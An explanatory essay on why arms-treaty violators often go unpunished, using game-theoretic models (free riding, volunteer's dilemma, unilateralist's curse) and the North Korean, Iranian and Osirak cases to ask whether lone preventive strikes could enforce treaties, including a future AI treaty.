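# Unilateral preventive strikes on weapons programs, and whether AI treaties would be enforced the same way

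## Why do treaty violators often go unpunished?

A preventive strike is an attack meant to stop a threat that may mature later, such as a rival's unfinished nuclear weapons program. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a wider war began in February 2026. All three target states belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which every member except five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons. No police force enforces arms treaties, so when one member cheats, the others must punish it themselves or let it go. A treaty limiting advanced artificial intelligence would have the same problem.

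In the winter of 2002–03, North Korea removed seals and monitoring equipment from its nuclear facilities, expelled the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 12 February 2003 the agency's 35-member Board of Governors declared North Korea in "further non-compliance" and reported it to the UN Security Council (IAEA, 2003). The vote was 31 to 0, with Russia and Cuba abstaining, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Restarts Reactor; IAEA Sends Resolution to UN*. Two weeks later American officials confirmed that North Korea had restarted a reactor able to make plutonium.

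The Council took up the matter on 9 April. UN News' *Security Council holds talks on DPR of Korea nuclear issue* recorded that its members "expressed their concern", but they took no other action. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Balks at U.S. Bid to Condemn N. Korea* (2003) explains that China blocked an American attempt at a condemnation, saying it would complicate diplomacy, and Russia sided with China. South Korea, although it borders North Korea, quietly lobbied Council members against a tough statement. North Korea had warned that it would treat economic sanctions as a war-like act. VOA News' *China, Russia Block UN Anti-North Korea Statement* (2003) reported that the two countries blocked another statement in July.

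Earlier threats help explain South Korea's caution. In June 1994 the United States proposed sanctions in stages, the harshest of which would have cut off about $1.8 billion in remittances from North Koreans living in Japan. North Korea answered that sanctions meant war and threatened to drown Seoul in a "sea of fire". The plan was dropped, as Paul (1996) recounts in *Strengthening the Non-Proliferation Regime*. Many countries would have gained from an end to North Korea's nuclear program, but South Korea would have suffered most of the retaliation.

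### The incentive to stand aside

Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the conditions that lead to it: each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, contributing probably takes more from a member than it gives back, and one member's choice has little effect on the rest. Each member can then reason that contributing is unnecessary if the others produce the good and wasted if they don't.

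In an arms treaty the obvious free rider is the state that arms while its neighbours hold back. Second-order free riding is harder to spot, because the state doing it keeps the treaty to the letter. It leaves to others the cost of punishing those who break it. The good it declines to pay for is collective punishment, which here always means joint punishment of a treaty violator by the other members. (The law of war uses the same words for the crime of punishing a population for the acts of individuals, a separate subject.)

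A small table shows the temptation to leave punishment to others. Suppose successful punishment is worth 5 to every member, including those that took no part, and each member that takes part loses 2 through reduced trade and exposure to retaliation. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters.

| The member's choice | Enough others punish | The others are exactly one member short | The others are further short |
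|---|---|---|---|
| Joins the punishment | 3 | 3 | −2 |
| Stands aside | 5 | 0 | 0 |

A member does better by 2 if it stands aside, whether enough others punish the violator without it or the effort would fail even with its help. Joining is the better choice only in the middle column, where the member's participation decides whether the punishment succeeds. In a treaty with scores of members, few governments will ever believe they are in that position. So everyone stands aside and gets 0, although each would have gotten 3 if all had joined.

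Without the middle column, the table would be a many-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which refusing to cooperate is the better choice whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that free-rider problems need not be that severe. A citizen may leave policing to millions of other taxpayers but find it worthwhile to join a vigilante group where there are no police. A state strong enough to stop the violator by itself is in a similar position. If no other state acts, it is in the middle column, though it would then have to bear the whole burden rather than a share of 2.

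Penalizing bystanders who fail to punish violators may not fully solve the problem, because someone must take on the burden of imposing those penalties too. The encyclopedia describes enforcement by penalty as replacing one free-rider problem with another, usually a more tolerable one.

People are less passive than the model predicts. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004), in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning*, start from the finding that many experimental subjects punish free riders at their own expense. They add that this usually brings the group little or no net gain, because punishment is costly and sometimes hits the wrong people. Laboratory subjects do not risk military retaliation, so the result applies only loosely to states.

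Governments have nonetheless punished alone when they could do so with little harm to themselves. Paul lists eleven cases between 1974 and 1990 in which nuclear safeguards disputes led to economic sanctions, among them Canada against India and the United States against Pakistan. The threat worked in two, South Korea and Taiwan, both under American military protection, and had moderate success in a third. Five of the targets had never signed the NPT, so these cases show supplier pressure more than treaty enforcement. They still suggest that finding a state willing to punish is only part of the difficulty. The punishments that a state will impose alone, with little harm to itself, have rarely changed the behavior of a target that did not already depend on it.

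### From the inspector to the Security Council

Paul notes that the NPT does not mention sanctions. Its members rely instead on the IAEA's Statute and the UN Charter, which together set out a process with several steps.

Enforcement begins with safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges members without nuclear weapons to accept them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). Inspectors who find a breach report it through the deputy director general for safeguards to the director general, and the case then goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, according to *Exposing nuclear non-compliance*. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and, under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, reports the non-compliance to all IAEA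 members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the Board has no discretion to withhold a finding, because the article uses the word "shall".

The Carnegie Endowment's *Strengthening Enforcement* calls the UN Security Council the ultimate enforcement authority for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Chapter VII of the UN Charter allows the Council to respond to a threat to international peace with sanctions or military force. A resolution needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The NPT allows these same five states to keep nuclear weapons.

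Governments have found ways to delay at every step of enforcement. The IAEA Board has to report a country to the UN Security Council only after finding it non-compliant, so the Board can delay by avoiding that term. *UN Security Council's Waning Role in Addressing Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Mutalov, 2025) describes how the Board deliberately left "non-compliance" out of its February 1993 resolution, after North Korea had refused a special inspection, and used the term only that April. With Iran, the delay came after the finding. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing. It passed the second resolution needed to report Iran to the Council almost fifteen months later, on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026).

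The wording of UN Security Council resolutions also matters. The United States and some others hold that a resolution binds UN members only if the Council "decides" something or uses an equivalent term. In May 1993, the Council's resolution on North Korea only "called upon" it to comply. The Council did not impose binding sanctions under Chapter VII until October 2006, after North Korea had exploded a nuclear device. Mutalov reports that when the Council censured North Korea's missile tests in July 2006, Russia and China insisted on leaving Chapter VII out of the text because they feared the United States would treat it as a licence to enforce the resolution alone. If he is right about their motive, the prospect of the United States acting alone weakened the joint response.

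The veto has shaped the Iranian case since the Board's second vote. UN sanctions on Iran had formally returned in 2025, when France, Germany and the United Kingdom invoked the "snapback" clause of the 2015 nuclear deal. China and Russia deny that the move was lawful, and the committee meant to oversee the sanctions had not met in the year since (Arab News, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Russia's ambassador said Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances" (The National, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of the sanctions, although eleven members voted for it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). The Council did meet on the Board's referral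 on 27 October, over both countries' objections, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from Press TV, part of Iran's state broadcaster.

Free riding does not explain this very well, because a free rider leaves enforcement to others, while a government that casts a veto blocks it. The United States and its European allies were ready to press Iran, but China and Russia refused to let them do so in the Council's name. In the simple free-rider model, every member gains when a violator is stopped. China and Russia either do not believe this or value something else more. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that all five permanent members have also, at one time or another, avoided enforcement precedents that might later limit their own freedom of action. Paul recalls that the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, was meant to prevent such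 obstruction by exempting the punishment of violators from the veto, but it was never adopted.

States do sometimes punish violators jointly. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the UN Security Council imposed an embargo, and after Iraq's defeat it ordered the country to dismantle its weapons programs. Paul wrote in 1996 that Iraq had reportedly complied in full. But states had united in response to an invasion, and Iraq's reported compliance followed a lost war and four years of sanctions. By Mutalov's count, the Council has passed eleven Chapter VII resolutions on North Korea since 2006, and North Korea still defies them.

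### Two routes to a bomb

How a state makes its explosive material determines what others can punish or bomb. One way is to run a reactor, which turns some of its uranium fuel into plutonium, and then extract the plutonium from the spent fuel in a chemical process called reprocessing. The Arms Control Association reported that the small reactor North Korea restarted in 2003 could make roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and a senior American official estimated that the spent fuel already in storage held enough for four to six weapons. Iraq's Osirak reactor and the Syrian building that Israel destroyed in 2007 are also examples of this method.

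Iran's program has centred on uranium enrichment. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment plants raise that share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Uranium with at least 20% counts as highly enriched, and weapons typically use about 90%. The later stages take much less work than the early ones, so Murphy can call 60% a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA estimates that before the June 2025 attacks Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further.

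Uranium enrichment is easier to hide than plutonium production. Mutalov writes that IAEA inspectors kept North Korea's plutonium plant under constant watch from 1994, but monitoring under the same deal failed to detect an enrichment program begun later in the decade. Enriched uranium is also easy to move. By September 2026, the IAEA believed that more than 200 kg of Iran's 60% enriched uranium was at one site, but it lacked the access to verify this or find the rest.

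### The case for a lone enforcer

A state that has given up on the Council can act alone, and one of the coercive tools Paul surveys is the preventive strike. A pre-emptive strike targets an enemy believed to be about to attack, for example by bombing missiles while their crews fuel them for launch. Bombing a reactor still under construction is preventive, because the reactor poses no immediate threat. It is disputed whether international law ever allows preventive strikes.

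The claim to be tested is that one state, if motivated enough, can punish a violator when the group does not. This follows from the table. If one member finds the violator dangerous enough to stop it alone, every other member can do nothing and still receive its payoff of 5. The state that acts doesn't need to win a vote at the IAEA or the UN Security Council, so a veto can't stop it. Second-order free riding continues, but it no longer does any damage because one state still punishes the violator.

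Some governments have reasoned much like this after a strike. In June 2011 the IAEA Board reported Syria to the Security Council over the building that Israel had bombed four years earlier. Russia voted against the referral, arguing that the site no longer existed and therefore threatened no one. Crail's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN* quotes a diplomat from a country that abstained as saying that "if there ever was a threat, it was destroyed by the Israelis."

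Unilateral strikes can serve as a general way to enforce treaties only if they end weapons programs or set them back a long way, and if the attacker bears most of the negative consequences. Some state must also be willing to strike each serious violator, even one that can shell a neighbour's capital. No government volunteered to strike North Korea in 2003, when it could shell Seoul.

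## When will one state strike while others wait?

A government considering a lone strike can compare attacking with staying at home. If it attacks, it pays a cost in aircraft, lives, diplomatic standing and retaliation, whether or not the bombs do their work. Call that cost c_i, where i stands for the state in question, since every state has its own figure. With probability p the strike succeeds and the state gains b_i, the value to it of no longer facing the weapon. Its expected gain from attacking is p × b_i − c_i. If it stays at home and nobody else acts, it gains nothing. It therefore strikes when

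p × b_i > c_i

Under the willingness condition, a state strikes alone when it expects to gain more than it loses. The condition does not include other states' gains and losses or the treaty, so a state may be willing to strike a target that has kept every promise and unwilling to strike a flagrant violator. The condition also assumes that a failed strike leaves matters as they were. If failure would drive the target to build faster, striking is worth less than the condition implies.

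States differ widely in how much they would gain from a strike. *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament* (Benson and Wen, 2010) describes a strong government facing a rival that may be building a bomb. How much it worries about the bomb depends on the rival. In the paper's example, Israel feels little threat from North Korean weapons but regards a nuclear Iran as a danger to itself. The strong government in the model always wins if it attacks, but it doesn't know whether the rival is dangerous. It attacks only if the probability that the rival is dangerous, multiplied by its worry, at least equals what it would lose by attacking. This is close to the willingness condition, except that the government is unsure of the target's motives instead of the raid's success. A real government is unsure of both and must discount its benefit for each.

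### A good that one state can supply

Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. For a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the amount everyone gets. A sea wall built in sections by different landowners, for example, protects them only up to the height of its lowest section. For a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

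A preventive strike is roughly a best-shot good, meaning that the result depends on the most effective single attempt. If one air force destroys a reactor, a second raid adds nothing, and ten failed raids don't add up to a success. Sanctions depend instead on many states acting together, and one large trading partner that keeps buying can undo much of the others' efforts.

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* calls global public goods that one state or a small group can supply "single best efforts". A review of the book gives the example of a missile system for diverting an asteroid. According to AI Impacts (2016), the hopeful side of the theory is that such a good will probably be supplied if at least one country has both the means and enough interest of its own. AI Impacts lists nuclear non-proliferation itself under "mutual restraint", because countries provide it by refraining from something. So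 a treaty can require restraint from every member but depend on one member to enforce it.

The asteroid comparison makes a strike look better than it is, though, because nobody wants the asteroid to land, and it can't retaliate against the country that diverts it or against that country's neighbours.

Best-shot goods also give bystanders an unusually strong reason to do nothing, because a second contribution is usually wasted. Theory predicts the most free riding for best-shot goods and the least for weakest-link goods, where a member that holds back reduces the amount everyone gets, including itself. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had subjects contribute in turn under the different rules, and the results strongly confirmed the prediction.

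### Six states and one target

Suppose six states all want a weapons program destroyed. The likely striker values the program's destruction at 100, and the other five value it at 20 each. Any state that strikes would lose 40. The numbers are invented, as in the earlier table of payoffs, but they illustrate how the same condition can produce a good result or either of two bad ones.

| Chance of success and side effects | Striker's expected gain | Expected gain of each other state | Expected gain of all six | Does the striker act? |
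|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6, no harm to others | +20 | +12 | +80 | Yes |
| p = 0.3, no harm to others | −10 | +6 | +20 | No |
| p = 0.6, each other state loses 20 | +20 | −8 | −20 | Yes |

With a 60% chance of success, the striker gives up 40 for an expected benefit of 60, so it attacks. The other five expect to gain 12 each without doing anything. None of them would have attacked alone, since each would have given up 40 for an expected benefit of 12. In this case, the claim that one willing state can replace collective punishment is true.

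At a 30% chance of success, the striker's expected benefit falls to 30, below its cost of 40, so nobody acts, even though the six states together would expect to gain 60. The other five could make the strike worthwhile for the striker by paying it a little over 2 each, and they would all still be better off. But each would rather the other four paid, so collecting the money recreates, on a smaller scale, the free-rider problem that the strike was supposed to avoid.

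The last row of the table adds a spillover cost, meaning harm to states other than the striker, such as retaliation, higher oil prices or refugees. If this cost is 20 for each of the five bystanders, each loses 8 on balance. The striker still expects to gain 20, so it attacks anyway, and the group ends up 20 worse off than if nobody had acted. The bystanders might be better off paying the striker not to attack, since 5 from each would exceed its expected gain. Such payments would reward any state able to make a credible threat to attack.

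In the example, the striker acts whenever the chance of success exceeds 40%. Without spillover costs, the group would want a strike whenever the chance exceeds 20%, so the striker is too cautious between 20% and 40%. With spillover costs, the group would want a strike only above 70%, so the striker is too willing to act between 40% and 70%. A strike by a state that meets the willingness condition may therefore help or harm the other members, and they can't tell which from its willingness alone.

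The doubt about the target that Benson and Wen describe also matters. If the chance of a successful raid is again 60%, but the striker believes there is only an even chance that the program would ever threaten it, its expected benefit drops from 60 to 30 and it no longer attacks. It would attack only if it were more than two-thirds sure of the danger. Different intelligence can therefore change whether a state strikes, even when the military plan stays the same.

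### When several states could act

In the example, only one state has enough reason to strike. If several did, each could hope that another would go first. Diekmann (1985) studied this situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Any one player can benefit the whole group by making a sacrifice, but everyone loses if nobody volunteers.

Take N states with equal stakes, and let b be the benefit after allowing for the chance of failure, with b greater than the cost c. A state that strikes gets b − c. A state that stands aside gets b, unless all the others stand aside too, in which case it gets nothing. Because the states are identical, it is natural to look for an equilibrium in which each stands aside with the same probability q. No state will leave its choice to chance unless both options are worth the same to it, which requires

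b − c = b × (1 − q^(N−1))

Solving this gives q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)). The chance that all N states stand aside is q multiplied by itself N times:

chance that nobody acts = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the cost of striking is half the benefit, the probability that neither of two states strikes is 0.25. With ten states, each strikes with a probability of only about 7%, and the probability that none does is about 0.46. Adding states therefore makes a strike less likely, and the probability of no strike approaches one half as the group grows. Waiting for others to act gives a state no advantage on average, because its expected gain is b − c, the same as if it had struck for certain.

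People volunteer more often than the theory predicts. *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game* (Diekmann, 1993) analysed the choices of 301 students who had shown that they understood the game. When volunteering cost each player half the benefit, 39% stood aside in two-player games, against a predicted 50%, and 72% did so in five-player games, against a predicted 84%. At these rates, randomly matched pairs would fail to produce a volunteer about 15% of the time and groups of five about 19%, compared with 25% and 42% in theory. Larger groups still do worse in the laboratory, but by much less than the theory predicts.

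Diekmann was mainly interested in unequal players. Each player's probability of acting has to keep the others indifferent between acting and waiting, and as a result the strongest player is the least likely to act. Diekmann illustrates the absurdity with three people watching a fourth drown. Only one of them can swim, yet in equilibrium the two non-swimmers are more likely than the swimmer to jump in. He also describes a price cartel in which one firm could punish a cheater more cheaply than the others could, and would therefore be the least likely to do it.

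Thomas Schelling's idea of a prominent solution, one that stands out to everybody without discussion, leads to the opposite prediction. All the players can see who has the most to gain or the least to lose, and they expect that player to act, so that player can't count on anyone else to do it. Diekmann's two-player games mostly support Schelling. In the most lopsided version, the benefit was 100, and acting cost the strong player 20 and the weak player 80. In equilibrium, the strong player stands aside 80% of the time. Only 16% of the students in the strong position stood aside, compared with 93% of those in the weak position.

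The five-player results are less reassuring. One player, in the strong position, had a cost of 40, and the other four had costs of 50. 70% of students in the strong position stood aside, compared with 44% of those in the weak one, so a small advantage in a larger group wasn't enough to settle who should act. The stakes were also small, at most about six dollars, and the students answered a questionnaire without being matched to real partners. The experiment can't show how governments behave, but they could plausibly follow the same pattern. When one state feels far more threatened than any other, everybody knows who is likely to strike, but if a violator threatens five neighbours about equally, each can wait for one of the other four to do it.

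### Reasons to wait

A government that declines to strike this month can reconsider next month, which creates a contest over who waits longest. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, analysed this contest through the story of a dragon that any one person could kill for the benefit of all. Each person knows what they would lose by fighting it, but not what anyone else would lose, and chooses how long to wait for someone else to act.

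A state that waits delays the benefit of a strike, but it may avoid the cost if another state acts first. Suppose destroying a weapons program is worth 100 to each state considering a strike, a month's delay reduces the striker's net gain by 5%, and there is a 10% chance that another state will strike during the month. A state whose cost is 20 loses 4 by waiting (5% of 80) and saves 2 on average (10% of 20), so it does better to strike now. A state whose cost is 60 loses 2 by waiting (5% of 40) and saves 6 on average (10% of 60), so it waits. The state with the lowest cost strikes first, though it may hesitate for a while because it can't be sure that its cost is the lowest.

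If every state knew how much each of the others stood to lose by striking, the one with the least to lose would have little reason to delay, since the others could clearly wait longer. States delay because they don't know this about each other. That uncertainty also gives governments a motive to look more reluctant than they are, in the hope that an ally will strike instead. But a violator that believes they are reluctant has less reason to stop.

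Some people volunteer immediately, even when they could wait for someone else to do it. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, gave every member of a small group except one a ten-dollar bonus. Any of the others could give up a small sum to help the one left out, and only the earliest volunteer had to pay. Each had thirty seconds to decide and could choose to volunteer immediately or at the last moment. When helping cost one dollar and volunteers stayed anonymous, about 22% wanted to be the one who helped, and another 38% were willing only as a last resort. When it cost four dollars, both shares fell to 15%, and 40% would not help even if nobody else could. A few eager volunteers can serve a whole group, but fewer people are eager when helping costs more, and a strike on a nuclear program is very expensive.

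The order in which states decide can matter as well as the delay. *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes* (Konrad 2024) examines players who can each neutralize some raiders before the raiders attack. Raids are fewest when the least attractive target decides first and the most attractive decides last. This is roughly the reverse of leaving the most threatened state to move first. Raiders who can choose among victims differ from a single treaty violator, so the result applies only where stopping one threat sends others elsewhere.

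A state may also wait when it has no ally to rely on. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled one state watching another's nuclear program with imperfect intelligence. The program has an early stage and a late stage, and luck partly determines both how fast it advances and what the watcher learns. If no deal stops the program, the watcher in the model waits to strike until a weapon seems close.

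An early attack brings the harms of war immediately, to stop a program that might have stalled by itself. While the program is in its early stage, the watcher can usually wait and strike later. Once the late stage begins, waiting another period could mean facing a nuclear-armed enemy. In the case Bas and Coe work through in their appendix, the watcher attacks immediately if it detects the late stage. If it detects nothing, it keeps revising its estimate of how far the program has advanced, and attacks when the estimate passes a threshold.

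The estimate rises even when no new evidence arrives. Let ε be the chance in each period that an early program reaches the late stage, and λ the chance that a late program produces a weapon. Everyone would notice the weapon, so the watcher can rule out that it already exists. After i periods without news, the estimate that the program has reached the late stage is

L / (E + L), where E = (1 − ε)^i and L = the sum, for j from 1 to i, of (1 − ε)^(i−j) × ε × (1 − λ)^j

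E is the chance that the program is still in its early stage, and L the chance that it has reached the late stage without yet producing a weapon. With a period of one year, ε at 20% and λ at 10%, the estimated chance that the program is in its late stage is 18% after one year without new evidence, 32% after two, 43% after three and 52% after four. A watching state with a threshold of 50% attacks in the fourth year, with a 48% chance that the program it bombs is still in its early stage. Bas and Coe thus show how a "mistaken" preventive war can follow from a reasonable decision. New evidence that the program was still in its early stage would have reset the estimate to zero and delayed the attack.

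With other figures, the watcher makes the opposite mistake. If ε is 10% and λ is 30%, the estimate never rises above 26%, however long the watcher goes without seeing a weapon. A program that reached the late stage long ago would probably have produced a visible weapon by now, so its absence is reassuring. The same watcher would never attack just because time had passed, and might learn that the program had reached the late stage only when a bomb appeared.

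Bas and Coe report that a program's progress, and intelligence estimates of that progress, explain how most such confrontations have gone. They also conclude that slowing nuclear programs or watching them more closely can encourage proliferation.

Waiting is also risky for the striker. In Benson and Wen's model, the cost of attacking, c_i, is higher when the opponent is armed, so a government that delays too long may find that this cost exceeds the expected benefit. A government that waits for proof of danger may have little time to strike before that happens.

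In the same model, even a government with little interest in nuclear weapons arms itself if it expects an attack, because the weapons would help it in the war. Its rival then has a reason to attack, because the government may be armed and dangerous. A state's willingness to strike may deter a violator with modest ambitions, but it can also lead the target to start the weapons program that the state fears.

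A state that others expect to strike also affects bargaining. Bas and Coe argue in a later paper that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or seems close to success. When it seems close to success, the threat of immediate conflict enforces the deal, but the terms must be more generous to the state giving up its program. A government that expects such terms will turn down an early offer and keep building. Its refusal may be an attempt to get better terms, even if it looks like defiance of the treaty.

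### Ten judges, one trigger

So far, the states that struck have mostly judged the odds correctly and differed from those that waited in what they stood to gain. States can also make different choices because some of them are wrong. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one estimates that the benefits exceed the risks and releases the aerosols, which affects all twenty.

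The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen too often when any member of a group can take it alone. In the basic model every member wants what is best for everybody, and the members' errors are random, with no general lean towards action. The trouble is that the most optimistic estimate decides. If each of N states independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a strike justified, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

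1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten fairly careful governments each have an independent 5% chance of bombing a target they should have left alone, the chance that at least one of them will do so is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a state in this position should assume its own estimate is the highest in the group, and strike only if the case still holds. In their example, the true value of an action and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. An agent alone should act on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two agents and to 1 with four. Alternatively, the states could pool their evidence or accept a majority vote. Pooling is awkward for a planned strike because the shared material may expose a spy or warn the target.

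A veto creates the reverse problem, because one member's mistake can block a justified action. Bostrom and colleagues use the UN Security Council as their example. If each of the five permanent members had an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a justified measure, at least one would veto it about 23% of the time. The Council's problem is worse than this figure indicates, because many real vetoes reflect national interest rather than honest error. A treaty that relies on the Council, and on individual states to strike when the Council fails, is exposed to both kinds of error, since one permanent member can block the Council and no one can block a state acting alone.

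The 40% figure assumes that the ten states judge the evidence independently. But governments often draw on the same satellite images, inspection reports and defectors, and allies share intelligence. If all ten states relied on one source, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of a mistaken strike would be 5%. If they formed two separate groups, each sharing a single view, the chance would be about 10%, and with five groups it would be about 23%. The true figure for any target lies somewhere between 5% and 40%, depending on the number of separate judgments, which may be far smaller than the number of states.

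The curse is mildest when states share the same sources, but consulting allies also helps least then, because shared sources don't make judgments better. If ten states were independent and each had a 5% chance of making the same error, the chance that six or more would make it is about three in a million, so a majority vote would be an excellent safeguard. If they all trusted one report that had a 5% chance of being wrong, a vote would be wrong 5% of the time, as often as one state acting alone.

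The number of states that might actually strike also matters. In the six-state example there was only one, because the others had too little to gain. The curse arises only when there are several, so with one the treaty depends on that government's judgment. But a single government can face the same choice many times during a program that lasts for decades. If it considers striking on ten occasions, with an independent 5% chance of error each time, the probability of at least one mistaken strike is again about 40%.

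Unequal stakes also weaken the advice to treat others' restraint as a warning. In Bostrom and colleagues' basic model, nineteen refusals are evidence that the action is a bad idea. With a preventive strike, a refusal may mean only that the state would gain little, or that it hopes another state will bear the burden. A government that sees no one else preparing to attack can't easily tell whether the others disagree or are free riding. It would learn more by asking what they would advise if they bore none of the burden, though they may have reasons to lie.

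Some critics doubt that the curse does much harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that many mavericks in history turned out to be right, though their contemporaries would have stopped them. One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues respond that such successes may be easier to remember than failures. They add that where other pressures hold people back too much, the curse can bring the amount of unilateral action closer to the right level.

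Free riding leads to too few strikes, so a defender of lone strikes could argue that a little overconfidence corrects for it. At best, this corrects the number of strikes but not the choice of targets. Overconfidence leads states to bomb harmless programs, which doesn't make up for the dangerous ones left standing when no state thinks a strike is worthwhile for itself.

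## What did Israel's 1981 strike on Osirak achieve, and at whose cost?

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, an unfinished French-built reactor near Baghdad. American officials later credited the raid with keeping Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein, from getting a nuclear bomb. Several scholars who have studied the Iraqi program think that the reactor could hardly have produced a bomb, and that Saddam began seriously trying to build one because Israel had attacked.

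### A reactor under watch

Iraq had originally asked for a more dangerous reactor than Osirak. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), Iraqi officials began negotiating around the end of 1974 for a gas-graphite reactor that could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead agreed to sell them a 70-megawatt research reactor, with its core in a pool of ordinary water, that would make far less plutonium. Saddam still gave Israel reason for alarm in September 1975, when he publicly called the purchase the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon.

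As an NPT member, Iraq had to accept IAEA inspections, and France added further checks. Bennett Ramberg's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*, published by the Arms Control Association, lists these checks as French managers on site until 1989, cameras around the core and seals on the fuel rods. France also promised to withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse. The reactor wasn't running when Israel attacked, so the IAEA had not yet settled the details of its own inspections.

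The fuel was itself a danger because France had agreed to supply uranium enriched to 93%, which is weapons grade. It shipped about 12 kg in 1980. France had tried to substitute Caramel, a fuel enriched to only 7%, but Iraq refused. French officials told Washington about secret measures to hinder any weapons use, such as irradiating the fuel beforehand. It is unclear whether they told Israel, according to *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), Shafaq News' reprint of a US National Security Archive essay.

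### Waiting for someone else

Israel first asked France to cancel the sale, without success. In April 1979 explosions damaged the reactor's core while it awaited shipment in a warehouse on the French coast. Bombs then struck the offices of French and Italian suppliers, and assassins killed three scientists who worked on the project. Israel was presumably responsible for these attacks, but they did not stop construction.

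On 17 July 1980 Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, asked the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to his home and made an emotional appeal for President Carter to stop further uranium shipments to Iraq. In *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), a cable sent two days after the raid, Lewis recalled warning at the time that Israel would probably act alone, perhaps within six months, unless French policy changed. When Lewis brought a reassuring reply in August, Begin answered that Israel did not intend to rely on promises.

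American diplomats did press France and Italy. Feith (1981), in *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, a memo he drafted for the national security adviser to send to President Reagan, judged that the pressure had not worked. In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that American and Israeli experts largely agreed about the program. The United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build weapons, but it believed that Iraq wanted the option. So the kind of disagreement over evidence that is behind the unilateralist's curse doesn't explain why Israel attacked and the United States did not. Israel had much more to lose from an Iraqi bomb.

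Iran attacked Osirak before Israel did, sending two jets to bomb the site on 30 September 1980, in the opening days of its war with Iraq. Fields (2025), in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, cites a CIA report that the jets hit only secondary buildings, but the raid frightened French and Italian technicians away for several months. Lewis became convinced that Israel had planned its own strike and called it off because Iran attacked first. If he was right, Israel behaved much as the theory of waiting predicts, holding back while another state took the risk and reviving its plan when the technicians returned.

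On 14 October, Begin's security cabinet debated whether to attack. Yigael Yadin, the deputy prime minister, and Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and whether a raid would succeed. They also expected serious political damage. According to the Arms Control Association, Begin declared that there would be no second Holocaust, then decided the matter by force of personality.

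Israel had a reason to strike earlier than the watching state in Bas and Coe's model, because bombing a running reactor might spread radioactive material. Its leaders believed they would lose the opportunity once Osirak started up, and Lewis reported that American experts also thought the reactor was nearly ready. An election was also three weeks away. The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak* reports that Begin admitted he feared his rival Shimon Peres would shelve the raid if he won.

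The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israel lost nobody.

### What Israel paid and what it escaped

On 19 June all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. They condemned the attack, declared Iraq entitled to redress and called on Israel to put its own nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards. They did not order Israel to do anything, because the text uses "calls upon" and "considers" but never "decides".

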